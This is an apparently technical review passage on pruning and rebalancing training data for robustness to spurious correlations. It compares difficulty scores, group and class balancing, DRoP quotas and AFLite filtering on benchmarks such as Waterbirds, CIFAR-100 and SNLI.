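When too few examples are kept, keeping the hardest ones lowers both worst-group and average accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 68.5% with 10% of the data kept to 31.9% with 5%, while random pruning scored 40.5% and 44.7% respectively. On MetaShift, keeping the hardest 10% already gave a worst-group accuracy of 11.4% and an average of 42.9%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The bias level does not predict this failure, because the hardest subsets still had lower bias levels than those chosen by any other rule that worked without group labels.

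On MultiNLI, a model trained on the hardest 10% of examples had an average accuracy of 19.5%. Guessing would give about 33%, since the three classes are about equally common. This suggests that the model learned patterns that usually point to the wrong answer, which can happen when a subset consists mostly of mislabeled sentence pairs and pairs whose usual cues are misleading.

Keeping easy examples is the standard advice when little data remains. This protects average accuracy but can hurt worst-group accuracy, which a test of average accuracy alone would miss. With 5% of Waterbirds kept, the easiest examples gave an average accuracy of 94.8%, almost the same as random pruning. Their worst-group accuracy was only 24.8%, which was 20 points lower than with random pruning and also lower than with the hardest examples.

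Dharmasiri and colleagues then separated the effect of difficulty from the effect of group sizes. They fixed the number of examples from each group, which kept the bias level the same, and varied only whether they chose the hardest, easiest or random examples within each group. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, the hardest examples gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than that of the other two subsets.

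Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, independently ran a similar test on 10% of Waterbirds. In an ordinary random subset, 4.0% of the examples were bias-conflicting and worst-group accuracy was 52.3%. Increasing the bias-conflicting share to 18.8%, with random selection within each group, raised worst-group accuracy to 63.7%. With the same group proportions, selecting the easiest examples gave 64.0%, but selecting the hardest gave 52.2%, which eliminated all of the gain from changing the proportions.

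The hardest examples in a group include blurred and mislabelled photographs of birds, from which the model learns little about a bird's shape. Clearer examples can outweigh these photographs in a large subset, but a very small subset of the hardest examples may contain little else.

### The same rule in other experiments

The point at which keeping hard examples starts to help varies widely between experiments. The table compares keeping the hardest 10% of the data by EL2N with keeping a random 10%. Each cell gives the worst-group accuracy for the hardest subset, then for the random one.

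| Dataset | Dharmasiri and colleagues | Fazla and Hashemi | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.5% / 40.5% | 88.1% / 62.2% | 31.0% / 52.3% |
| cMNIST | 87.9% / 24.8% | 52.7% / 1.8% | not tested |
| MetaShift | 11.4% / 58.5% | 35.2% / 66.0% | not tested |
| UrbanCars-B | 44.4% / 32.4% | 28.5% / 51.1% | not tested |

The results agree on cMNIST and MetaShift but point in opposite directions on UrbanCars-B and, in one of the three papers, on Waterbirds. Differences in class weighting and training settings could explain some of the disagreement. Chance also matters, since Fazla and Hashemi's MetaShift figure for the hardest examples had a standard deviation of 19.6 points over three runs.

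In Zhang and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, training on the hardest examples still gave worse results than training on random ones when 30% of the data was kept (64.2% against 67.5%), but better results when 50% was kept (72.9% against 68.8%). All four results were below the 80.1% from the full training set. The pattern was reversed on Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures with spurious backgrounds, where the hardest examples did better than random ones with 10% to 30% kept and worse with 50%.

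The network trained on the pruned data matters as well. Zhang and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, on the same Waterbirds subsets. With half the data kept, it scored 63.2% when trained on the hardest examples by EL2N and 68.6% when trained on random ones, so the advantage that hard examples had with ResNet-50 disappeared. When forgetting counts were used to choose 10% of the data, worst-group accuracy was 31.6% with ResNet-50 and 3.9% with the transformer. A robustness check on one model may therefore not hold for another trained on the same pruned data.

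### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to leave out the examples with the highest difficulty scores. Dharmasiri and colleagues dropped the hardest 3% before selecting difficult examples. This raised the bias level slightly, because bias-conflicting examples are common among the highest scores, but it improved worst-group accuracy where that accuracy had collapsed under the original rule. The change helped on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C when 2% or 5% of the data was kept, and on MetaShift when up to 10% was kept.

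Stratified and median selection go further in the same direction, with the same trade-off. With 10% of MetaShift kept, they gave 63.1% and 67.5%, compared with 11.4% for the hardest examples. With 10% of Waterbirds kept, where training on the hardest examples had not caused a collapse, median selection lowered worst-group accuracy from 68.5% to 47.2%. The right selection rule therefore depends on whether the subset is small enough for training on the hardest examples to cause a collapse, and that size differs between datasets.

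To check this without group labels, Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest keeping enough of the hardest examples that average accuracy is at least as high as with a random subset of the same size. This check would have caught the failures on MetaShift and MultiNLI, but not those on CelebA at 40% or CivilComments at 60%. In those two cases, keeping the hardest examples gave higher average accuracy than random pruning, but worst-group accuracy was about 20 and 17 points lower, respectively.

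Fazla and Hashemi try to repair the score itself by measuring the difficulty of the background and the bird separately. They first train a network that gives extra weight to examples it already fits well, which pushes it to rely on the shortcut. They then add its log-probabilities to a second network's outputs during training, so the second network has to learn what the shortcut doesn't explain. Each network's average loss gives a separate score. Their method first keeps examples that are hard for the shortcut network, then fills the remaining places from the other examples using the second score. With 10% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced training on all the data. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

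Zhang and colleagues aim for coverage instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's embedding into many separate visual features, to list what each image contains. Each additional image with a common feature adds less to a subset's value. The method also gives extra credit for features shared with similar images, which keeps isolated oddities from dominating. With 10% of Waterbirds, it reached 68.6%, 16 points above random pruning. Bias-conflicting examples made up 18.8% of this subset, which also did better than the random examples drawn in the same proportions for their test of group sizes.

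### Natural shifts

A spurious correlation is a demanding test for pruning because the result depends on one small group. Pruning mostly has smaller effects under shifts in style or image quality. In 2022, Sorscher and colleagues pruned ImageNet by SelfSup score and tested ResNet-50 models on 17 datasets with image distortions and changes of style. The table shows average accuracy across these datasets.

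| Share of ImageNet removed | Easiest images removed | Hardest images removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| 10% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| 20% | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| 30% | 57.8% | 54.0% |
| 40% | 57.4% | 51.6% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 49.8% |

Removing the easiest half of the images lowered OOD accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Another ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet with different software, scored 55.9%, so the training recipe mattered about as much as removing half of the data. Removing the hardest images first lowered OOD accuracy more, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. Sorscher and colleagues conclude that pruning did not hurt OOD accuracy relative to an unpruned model with similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but they leave open whether it ever consistently helps.

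More recent results for EL2N are less favourable. Zhang and colleagues found that it did worse than random pruning on almost every ImageNet variant they tested. With 10% of ImageNet kept, it scored 9.3% on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, against 15.8% for random pruning. EL2N also did much worse on ordinary validation images, so it is fairer to compare subsets of different sizes that give similar validation accuracy. ImageNet-D in the table consists of artificially generated images.

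| Training subset | Validation | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 64.2% | 49.3% | 24.1% | 6.3% |
| EL2N 50% | 64.1% | 45.2% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| Random 10% | 48.6% | 36.3% | 15.8% | 2.9% |
| EL2N 30% | 45.4% | 23.4% | 19.4% | 3.6% |

In the first pair, the model trained on the examples selected by EL2N is slightly less accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-D and four points worse on ImageNet-V2. In the second pair, the EL2N model does better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-D despite its lower validation accuracy, but far worse on ImageNet-V2. These results don't consistently show that hard examples make a model more robust to these shifts than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Even the concept-based method, which helped a lot on Waterbirds, was at most 1.7 points ahead of random pruning on ImageNet-R.

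Smaller training sets might still help indirectly, because a model trained on fewer examples from one source has fewer chances to learn that source's quirks. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) examined this idea in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, using BERT-type language models trained on random subsets of various sizes. They changed the models to need less data for a given accuracy, for example by making them larger, and compared OOD accuracy at equal in-distribution accuracy. Larger models needed less data on every task, but they were more robust on average only in sentiment analysis, not in question answering or in judging how two sentences relate. At equal in-distribution accuracy, models given no training examples from the source were no more robust than models fine-tuned on some.

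Two studies found that pruning improved other kinds of robustness, but neither result implies better accuracy on sketches, or on waterbirds in a forest. In a study by He and colleagues, removing 30% of ImageNet slightly improved a model's ability to recognise that an image belongs to none of its classes, from 21.98% to 22.61% on a standard measure. In *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), keeping easy examples made networks more resistant to tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image.

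Pruning can help far more on a shifted test set when the person choosing the data knows what the shift will be. *DataS^3* (Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from five real applications, each with several places or conditions where a model might be used. One application, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs of animals from 323 automatic cameras. Existing selection methods consistently failed to choose data suited to the particular deployments. For iWildCam, Hulkund and colleagues also made subsets by hand, keeping only photographs from cameras within 100 km of the intended location and dropping species that do not occur there. Across the benchmark, hand-made subsets beat training on all the data by up to 51.3%. A difficulty score computed on the training set alone can't be used to tailor data this way, because a photograph's score is the same wherever the model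 will be used.

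## Discarding data to balance groups and classes

Difficulty scores identify bias-conflicting examples only indirectly, and not always reliably. A developer who already knows each training example's group doesn't need a score. Group balancing keeps all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from every other group. On Waterbirds, this means keeping 56 images from each of the four groups and discarding the other 4,571. Half of the remaining images in each class then show the bird on water and half on land, so the background no longer helps to predict the class.

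Group balancing was competitive with much more elaborate methods when Idrissi and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks in 2021, even though it discards most of the data. It keeps less than 5% of each of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and about 19% of the four-group version of CivilComments.

### Simple balancing against more elaborate methods

Idrissi and colleagues compared ERM with six alternatives. Two of them, group balancing and class balancing, discard data to make the groups or classes equal in size. Class balancing needs no group labels. Two others reweight the data instead, so that each training batch contains, on average, equal numbers of examples from each group or each class.

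The last two methods adapt to the model's errors. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds in 2019, gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest current loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for training. It trains a first model briefly, then trains a second on a dataset that contains many copies of each example the first model got wrong.

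Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method as thoroughly as the ERM baseline, using labelled validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class balancing | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
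| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group balancing | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the highest mean, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group balancing averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because its shortcut is mild. Most sentence pairs contain no negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Group balancing discards 197,049 pairs to remove a correlation that affects few of them.

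Class balancing did worse than ERM overall. Idrissi and colleagues' suggestion that it can miss the rare groups explains at most part of this. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the rarest group is in the smallest class, and class balancing keeps all of that class. It does shrink other small groups, such as landbirds on water, which fall from 184 images to about 56. On MultiNLI, the classes are already almost equal, so the method removes only 309 of 206,175 pairs, yet it scored 2.7 points below ERM. Differences of that size in the table may therefore be mostly noise.

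Group labels were more valuable for choosing a model than for training it. When the validation data had group labels, group balancing beat ERM by 5.3 points on average. Without those labels, group balancing lost 10.4 points, group DRO 14.9 and group reweighting 17.2. Group balancing lost the least of the seven methods, which made it the best of them at 68.4%, but that was still well below ERM with a labelled validation set.

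Discarding data also had practical advantages over reweighting. One pass through the data took 5 minutes with group balancing, 33 with group reweighting and 39 with group DRO. Models trained with group reweighting or group DRO reached their best worst-group accuracy early and then deteriorated, so they needed early stopping. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group balancing.

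These experiments used ResNet-50 and BERT, two now-old models pretrained on large datasets. Idrissi and colleagues wondered whether the benchmarks were too easy, because so little data was needed. A few hundred bird photographs may be enough to adapt a network that already recognises birds, but probably not to train one from scratch.

### Why less data can help

According to standard learning theory, discarding data should do harm. The theory bounds the error of the worst classifier that fits the training set, and more classifiers fit a smaller set, so the bound can only get worse. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) instead analyze the particular classifier that training finds.

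They study linear classifiers on separable data, where some straight boundary classifies every training example correctly. On such data, training with the usual logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. With only one feature, the boundary lies midway between the closest points of the two classes. Its position therefore depends only on those two points, and the point from a larger class tends to be more extreme.

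Suppose a large class has 10,000 examples with a mean of −4 and a small class has 100 with a mean of 4. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a boundary at zero would treat them equally. How far each class reaches towards the other depends on the tail function U(n), the distance above the mean that one example in n exceeds on average:

$$U(n) = F^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

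Here F is the cumulative distribution function, measured from the mean. For a normal distribution, U(10,000) is about 3.72 and U(100) about 2.33. The large class therefore reaches up to roughly −4 + 3.72 = −0.28, and the small class reaches down to roughly 4 − 2.33 = 1.67. The boundary is halfway between them:

$$\frac{-0.28 + 1.67}{2} = \frac{3.72 - 2.33}{2} \approx 0.70$$

The boundary has shifted by 0.70 towards the small class, so the classifier gets about one in 2,100 new examples of that class wrong, compared with one in 32,000 for a boundary at zero. If a developer randomly discards 9,900 examples of the large class, both classes extend about 2.33 from their means, and the boundary returns to zero apart from chance variation.

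The result depends on the shape of the distribution. If each class instead follows a uniform distribution of width 1, the tail values are 0.4999 and 0.49, and the shift is only 0.005. Even 100 examples come close to the fixed edge of the distribution, so balancing does not help. It can make the result slightly worse, because a smaller sample gives a less precise estimate of the edge.

When the groups are unequal but the classes are not, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Chaudhuri and colleagues use one core and one spurious feature, with each group centred on its own combination of the two. They prove that if the large groups reach far enough beyond the small ones, ERM converges to the classifier it would learn without the small groups, because the rare examples are too far from the boundary to affect it. The difference in reach must be at least about twice the distance by which the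 spurious feature moves a group's centre. With the sizes above, the difference is 1.39, so the proof covers spurious features that move the centre by up to about 0.70.

The same geometry helps to explain why discarding data differs from reweighting it. Giving an example more weight doesn't move it, so the maximum-margin boundary stays the same, but deleting an extreme example can shift the boundary. Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting therefore has no lasting effect on a linear classifier trained on separable data without regularisation.

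Although deep networks are not linear, their last layer usually is. Chaudhuri and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on all the data and retrained only that layer on a group-balanced subset. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Reducing the layer's 2,048 inputs to four combined features gave similar gains. The leading features also had long tails, unlike a uniform distribution. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude only that the mechanism might contribute to the success of balancing. That caution seems right because the experiments don't separate the mechanism from other explanations. Idrissi and colleagues found a gain of only 3.6 points on Waterbirds, mainly because their ERM baseline was much higher.

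### How pruning can delete a whole class

Equal class sizes are not necessarily the best target, because some classes are harder to learn than others. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) trained the image network VGG-19 on all of CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes. Average accuracy was 70.0%, but worst-class accuracy (the lowest accuracy on any single class) was only 35.8%.

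Pruning by score can make this gap much wider. Dynamic uncertainty, which keeps the examples whose predicted probability for the correct class fluctuates most during training, had arguably the best average accuracy of the methods tested with VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. But when it kept 10% of the dataset, it removed some classes entirely. It tended to remove the most from the classes on which a model trained on all the data was least accurate, probably because the probability of the correct class stays low throughout training for many of their examples.

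A model can't recognise a class missing from its training set, so its worst-class accuracy is zero. Average accuracy barely falls, because each class makes up only 1% of the test images.

### Quotas based on difficulty

To find better proportions, Vysogorets and colleagues analyse two overlapping classes with a single feature. In their example, the easy class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier assigns everything above a threshold t to the hard class. Its error rates are

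$$R_{\text{easy}}(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1-t}{0.5}\right), \qquad R_{\text{hard}}(t) = \Phi(t-1)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the classes are equal in size, the lowest average error is at t = −0.17. The classifier then gets 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class wrong.

The error on the worse class is lowest when the two error rates are equal. Setting (−1 − t)/0.5 equal to t − 1 gives t = −1/3, where both are 9.1%. Ordinary training finds this threshold if the class sizes are in proportion to the standard deviations, here one easy example for every two hard ones. To reach it while keeping half of the data, a developer would keep one third of the easy class and two thirds of the hard class. The average error on the original classes rises from 8.5% to 9.1%.

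Real networks don't come with a known standard deviation for each class, so the method that Vysogorets and colleagues propose, DRoP (distributionally robust pruning), uses validation errors instead. Let d be the kept fraction for the whole dataset, N its size, N_k the size of class k and r_k the preliminary model's validation accuracy on that class. The fraction of class k to keep is

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k} \frac{N_k}{N}(1-r_k)$$

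Z is the average error rate, so a class with twice the average error keeps twice the overall fraction. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a preliminary model and measure its accuracy on each class with held-out data. A tenth of the usual training time was enough in their tests.
2. Calculate the quotas.
3. If a quota is above 1, keep the whole class and share the surplus among the other classes in proportion to their error rates. Repeat until no quota is above 1.
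4. Fill each quota with randomly chosen examples from the class.

Suppose there are three classes of 1,000 images with error rates of 5%, 15% and 40%, and the developer wants to keep 60% of the data, or 1,800 images. The formula gives 150, 450 and 1,200 images, but the third class only has 1,000. The surplus of 200 goes to the first two classes in the ratio 5 to 15, for final sizes of 200, 600 and 1,000.

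Validation errors are only a rough substitute for standard deviations. In the two-class example, with error rates of 4.8% and 12.1%, DRoP would keep about 29% of the easy class and 71% of the hard class. This overcorrects, giving an error of 11.1% on the easy class and 8.2% on the hard one. The worst-class error still falls from 12.1% to 11.1%, but this is only about a third of the possible improvement. Vysogorets and colleagues note that the approximation works best when the standard deviations are similar.

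### Why random choice within classes works better

The table shows results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 with half of the data kept. "DRoP quotas" means that DRoP set the class sizes and the named method chose the examples within each class.

| Training set | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 70.0% | 35.8% |
| Random | 64.8% | 30.1% |
| Random, DRoP quotas | 63.7% | 45.4% |
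| GraNd | 58.5% | 31.7% |
| GraNd, DRoP quotas | 55.9% | 30.1% |
| Forgetting counts | 65.2% | 34.0% |
| Forgetting counts, DRoP quotas | 64.8% | 34.0% |

With DRoP quotas and random selection, worst-class accuracy was 9.6 points higher than with the full dataset. Training on all the data with more weight on high-error classes raised it by only 5.7 points. The quotas alone don't explain the gain, because they didn't help when examples were selected by forgetting counts and slightly hurt when examples were selected by GraNd.

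The two-class example suggests why. Suppose a pruning rule removes the easiest examples, those within 0.4 of their class's mean. It removes 58% of the easy class and 31% of the hard class, which brings the proportions closer to the ideal ones. But every removed example was well on the correct side of the threshold, so removing them doesn't change the number of training mistakes at that threshold or any close to it. The best threshold stays at −0.17, and the error rates on new data stay at 4.8% and 12.1%. Keeping random samples of the same sizes instead would move the threshold to −0.28 and change the error rates to 7.6% and 10.0%.

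Vysogorets and colleagues prove this for any sufficiently small distance from the mean. The proof covers only rules that remove typical examples, but their experiments with other scores support the same conclusion. Random samples with the same class sizes as the subsets selected by GraNd or forgetting counts often gave better worst-class accuracy than those subsets. Similarly, in the Waterbirds experiments that held group sizes fixed, the hardest examples within each group did no better than random ones.

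The gains over the full dataset were smaller on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With half the data kept, DRoP with random selection raised worst-class accuracy from 84.8% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.8% to 20.0% on TinyImageNet. With 30% kept, worst-class accuracy fell below the full-data result on all three datasets but was still far higher than with plain random pruning.

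Vysogorets and colleagues also tried DRoP on Waterbirds, with quotas that favoured the groups where the model did worst. Worst-group accuracy improved significantly and roughly matched that of JTT and several other methods that train on the full dataset. However, they took most of the comparison figures from another publication, and they describe their study of group robustness as preliminary.

DRoP's average accuracy on Waterbirds fell sharply when it kept 40% of the data or less. This is partly because the average, as is usual, weights each group's accuracy by its share of the full training set. Keeping 10% of the data leaves only about 480 images, and the two bias-conflicting groups, which have 240 images in total, could make up half of them. The bias-aligning groups lose most of their images but still account for 95% of the weighted average. When every test image was counted equally instead,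 DRoP compared well with the other pruning methods.

### Later tests of class quotas

More recent results for DRoP are mixed. Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026) tested it in *RCAP* under its earlier name, MetriQ, alongside their own method. They report worst-group accuracy but treat each class as a group, even on Waterbirds, so their figures don't show whether a model relies on the background. The table gives worst-class accuracy.

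| Dataset | All data | DRoP, 50% kept | DRoP, 10% kept | RCAP, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 90.5% | 71.3% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 11.0% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet | 20.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Waterbirds | 90.3% | 89.2% | 79.1% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 90.1% | 91.7% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| iNaturalist | 69.7% | 66.0% | 65.1% | 68.5% |

When Hassan and colleagues kept half of CIFAR-100, DRoP scored slightly below training on the full dataset and did not repeat its earlier gain of almost ten points. They used a different network with a much higher starting score, so there may have been less room to improve. DRoP did better on CelebA and iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, where the classes are very unequal.

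The zeros on ImageNet are harder to interpret. The quota formula may have caused them, because it allots no examples to a class without validation errors. An accurate model tested on a few dozen images per class will probably have several such classes. But three other pruning methods also scored zero there, so the cause may lie in the experiment as a whole. A minimum quota for every class would be a simple way to keep the formula from dropping a class entirely.

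RCAP recalculates the quotas after every epoch. The number of examples it takes from a class is proportional to the square root of the product of the class's share of the dataset and its total loss. Among classes of equal size, one with four times the loss therefore gets twice as many examples. Within each class, RCAP samples high-loss examples more often, but it caps the loss used for sampling so that mislabelled examples don't dominate.

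Apart from its quotas, RCAP also benefits from choosing a new 10% of the data in every epoch, so during training it can use far more images than a method that discards 90% at the start. Drawing a new random 10% each epoch gave 35% to 36% on CIFAR-100, which accounts for much of RCAP's lead over DRoP's 11.0%. Choosing a new subset each epoch saves computing time, but the developer has to keep the full dataset.

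No set of quotas is best for every purpose. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) separates the error from pruning into two parts: how well the subset represents each class, and how far its class proportions are from those that matter in use. Reweighting the classes after pruning can correct the proportions, but it can't restore variety to a class that has lost too many examples. A subset chosen for overall accuracy can therefore be poor for mean per-class accuracy, and vice versa.

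### Exact balance is often unnecessary

Balancing groups can discard a lot of data because every group is cut to the size of the smallest. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether equal groups are the only good option. They modelled a core and a spurious feature that were equally easy to detect, then calculated the best linear classifier for many different group proportions and its accuracy on balanced groups. Equal groups gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the combinations, some of them substantially unequal, gave at least 91.8%.

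This calculation leaves out the size of the training set. In practice, stopping short of exact balance also lets a developer keep more data, so the case for it may be stronger than it appears from these figures. Pan and colleagues also derive the change in group proportions that would raise accuracy fastest from a given starting point. This change often differs from moving straight towards balance, and in experiments on images and text it was more efficient for some starting proportions.

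For some groups, the share of the data they make up hardly affects a model's accuracy on them. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A model for chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A model for skin lesions, however, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

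The distance between groups in the pretrained model's embeddings helped predict which groups would benefit, while rarity, low initial accuracy and unequal class sizes did not. If the model already represents two groups in nearly the same way, what it learns from one carries over to the other. Alloula and colleagues defined groups by a single attribute, such as age, rather than by class and attribute together, so changing a group's share did not necessarily strengthen or weaken a shortcut. Their results are therefore less relevant to cases like Waterbirds.

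### Unknown groups, several shortcuts and tiny minorities

Group balancing needs group labels for every training example. Without them, a developer can try to detect the bias-conflicting examples first. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) measures how sensitive a trained model is to small changes in each image, uses this to flag likely bias-conflicting images, and samples those more often. In a single run on one dataset, Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the method flagged about twice as many images as there were bias-conflicting ones.

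False alarms do little harm here because the method only reweights the data. Missed detections do more harm when a method discards data. If the detector misses a waterbird on land, the image counts as part of a large group, and balancing will probably discard it.

Wrong or irrelevant group labels can also undermine a method. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which group DRO failed because the groups did not match the spurious correlation. Each group contained both bias-aligning and bias-conflicting examples, so giving a group more weight strengthened both. Balancing would have the same problem. For instance, balancing Waterbirds by the photographer's gender would not remove the correlation between bird type and background.

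Even with correct labels, balancing one spurious feature can leave another untouched. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. When both the background and the nearby object were spurious, methods that reduced a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on the other.

This can happen with group balancing. Suppose each class has 4,000 images, and the background and the object each match the class in 95% of them, independently of each other. Balancing by background alone leaves 200 images of each type of car on each background, or 800 in total. The background no longer helps a model tell the cars apart, but the object still matches the class in 95% of the images, so the model can label most of them correctly without learning the shape of a car.

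Balancing both background and object requires eight groups. The two smallest would have ten images each: urban cars with a country background and a country object, and country cars with an urban background and an urban object. Cutting every group to that size would leave 80 of the 8,000 images. Each further two-valued feature doubles the number of groups, and some are likely to be empty. In text, where almost any word can become a spurious feature, some researchers argue that balancing cannot succeed at all.

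Even with only one spurious feature, a tiny minority group causes the same difficulty. If Waterbirds had five waterbirds on land instead of 56, group balancing would leave 20 images, and the model would have to learn what waterbirds on land look like from five of them. Keeping more images from the large groups would preserve variety in the birds but also some of the spurious correlation, and no choice of proportions would add more images of waterbirds on land.

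## Filtering out examples that are too easy

Group balancing is impractical for most text because there are too many possible spurious features to list. Researchers working on language data have therefore looked for ways to remove shortcuts without identifying them first. If a very simple model can label an example correctly, the example probably contains a shortcut, since a simple model can't do the task properly. Removing such examples should leave a training set on which shortcuts no longer work well.

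### Annotation artefacts

Most of this work uses natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI. The first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is "neutral" if the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, has about 550,000 pairs. Its premises describe photographs, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. As in MultiNLI, the workers' habits left clues to the label, called annotation artefacts, such as the words "nobody" or "sleeping" in contradictions.

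Some words predict the label almost perfectly. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) found that 2,368 of the SNLI training pairs containing "nobody" are labeled "contradiction" and only 13 have another label. The word "favorite" tends to appear in pairs labeled "neutral", probably because a photo caption rarely reveals what anyone likes best.

A model can use these clues without reading the premise. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 72.0% of held-out SNLI pairs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.

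### AFLite

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes the examples that a linear classifier finds predictable. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of common-sense questions in which one of two nouns fits a blank. Le Bras and colleagues then tested it on other datasets. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data (10% for SNLI) and discard that part.
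2. Use this model to compute an embedding of every other example. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
3. Split the examples at random, train a linear classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the other. Do this for many random splits.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and return to step 3. Stop when the dataset reaches a target size, or when too few examples score above a threshold.

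Le Bras and colleagues used 64 splits per round in their strictest filtering of SNLI. They trained each classifier on 50,000 examples and, in each round, removed up to 10,000 examples that scored at least 0.75. In the first round, an example would be held out about 58 times. If the classifiers got it right 52 of those times, its score would be 52/58, or about 0.90.

Memorisation can't raise this score, because no classifier predicts an example it trained on, but it can affect EL2N. The repeated rounds also matter, because removing some easily predicted examples changes which clues work best on the rest. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of examples in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa reached 72.1% accuracy on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

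To measure robustness, they used a milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI pairs, about a third of the dataset. One of their test sets, HANS, targets three shortcuts:

- Shared words: assuming that a premise entails any sentence built from its words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer thanked the judge".
- Subsequence: assuming that it entails any unbroken run of its words. "The nurse beside the driver slept" does not entail "the driver slept".
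- Constituent: assuming that it entails any complete clause inside it. "If the baker slept, the bread burned" does not entail "the baker slept".

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Training set | Shared words | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
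| AFLite 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

These are large gains over the random subset and the full dataset, although the constituent figure for AFLite had a standard deviation of 15 points over five runs. The gains may also overstate what the model learned. No premise in this comparison entails its hypothesis, so a model that simply predicts entailment less often would also score higher.

Results on broader tests were less impressive. Across seven categories of hand-written diagnostic questions and stress tests, the AFLite model scored between 2.7 points below and 2.1 points above the model trained on all of SNLI. On Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to defeat existing models, it scored 0.8 to 6.6 points higher in all three rounds after further training on each round's data.

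AFLite worked less well on images. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. A large image network scored 20.6% on it after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on the 40% that AFLite kept, and 8.5% after training on a random 40%. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that losing data hurts language models less because their pretraining is much stronger.

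### What AFLite costs on ordinary data

In the best-known AFLite result, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI falls from 92.6% to 62.6%. The lower figure comes from a test set from which AFLite had also removed the predictable examples, so the drop shows how much harder the remaining examples are, not how much accuracy the model lost in becoming more robust. Human accuracy also fell on these examples, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

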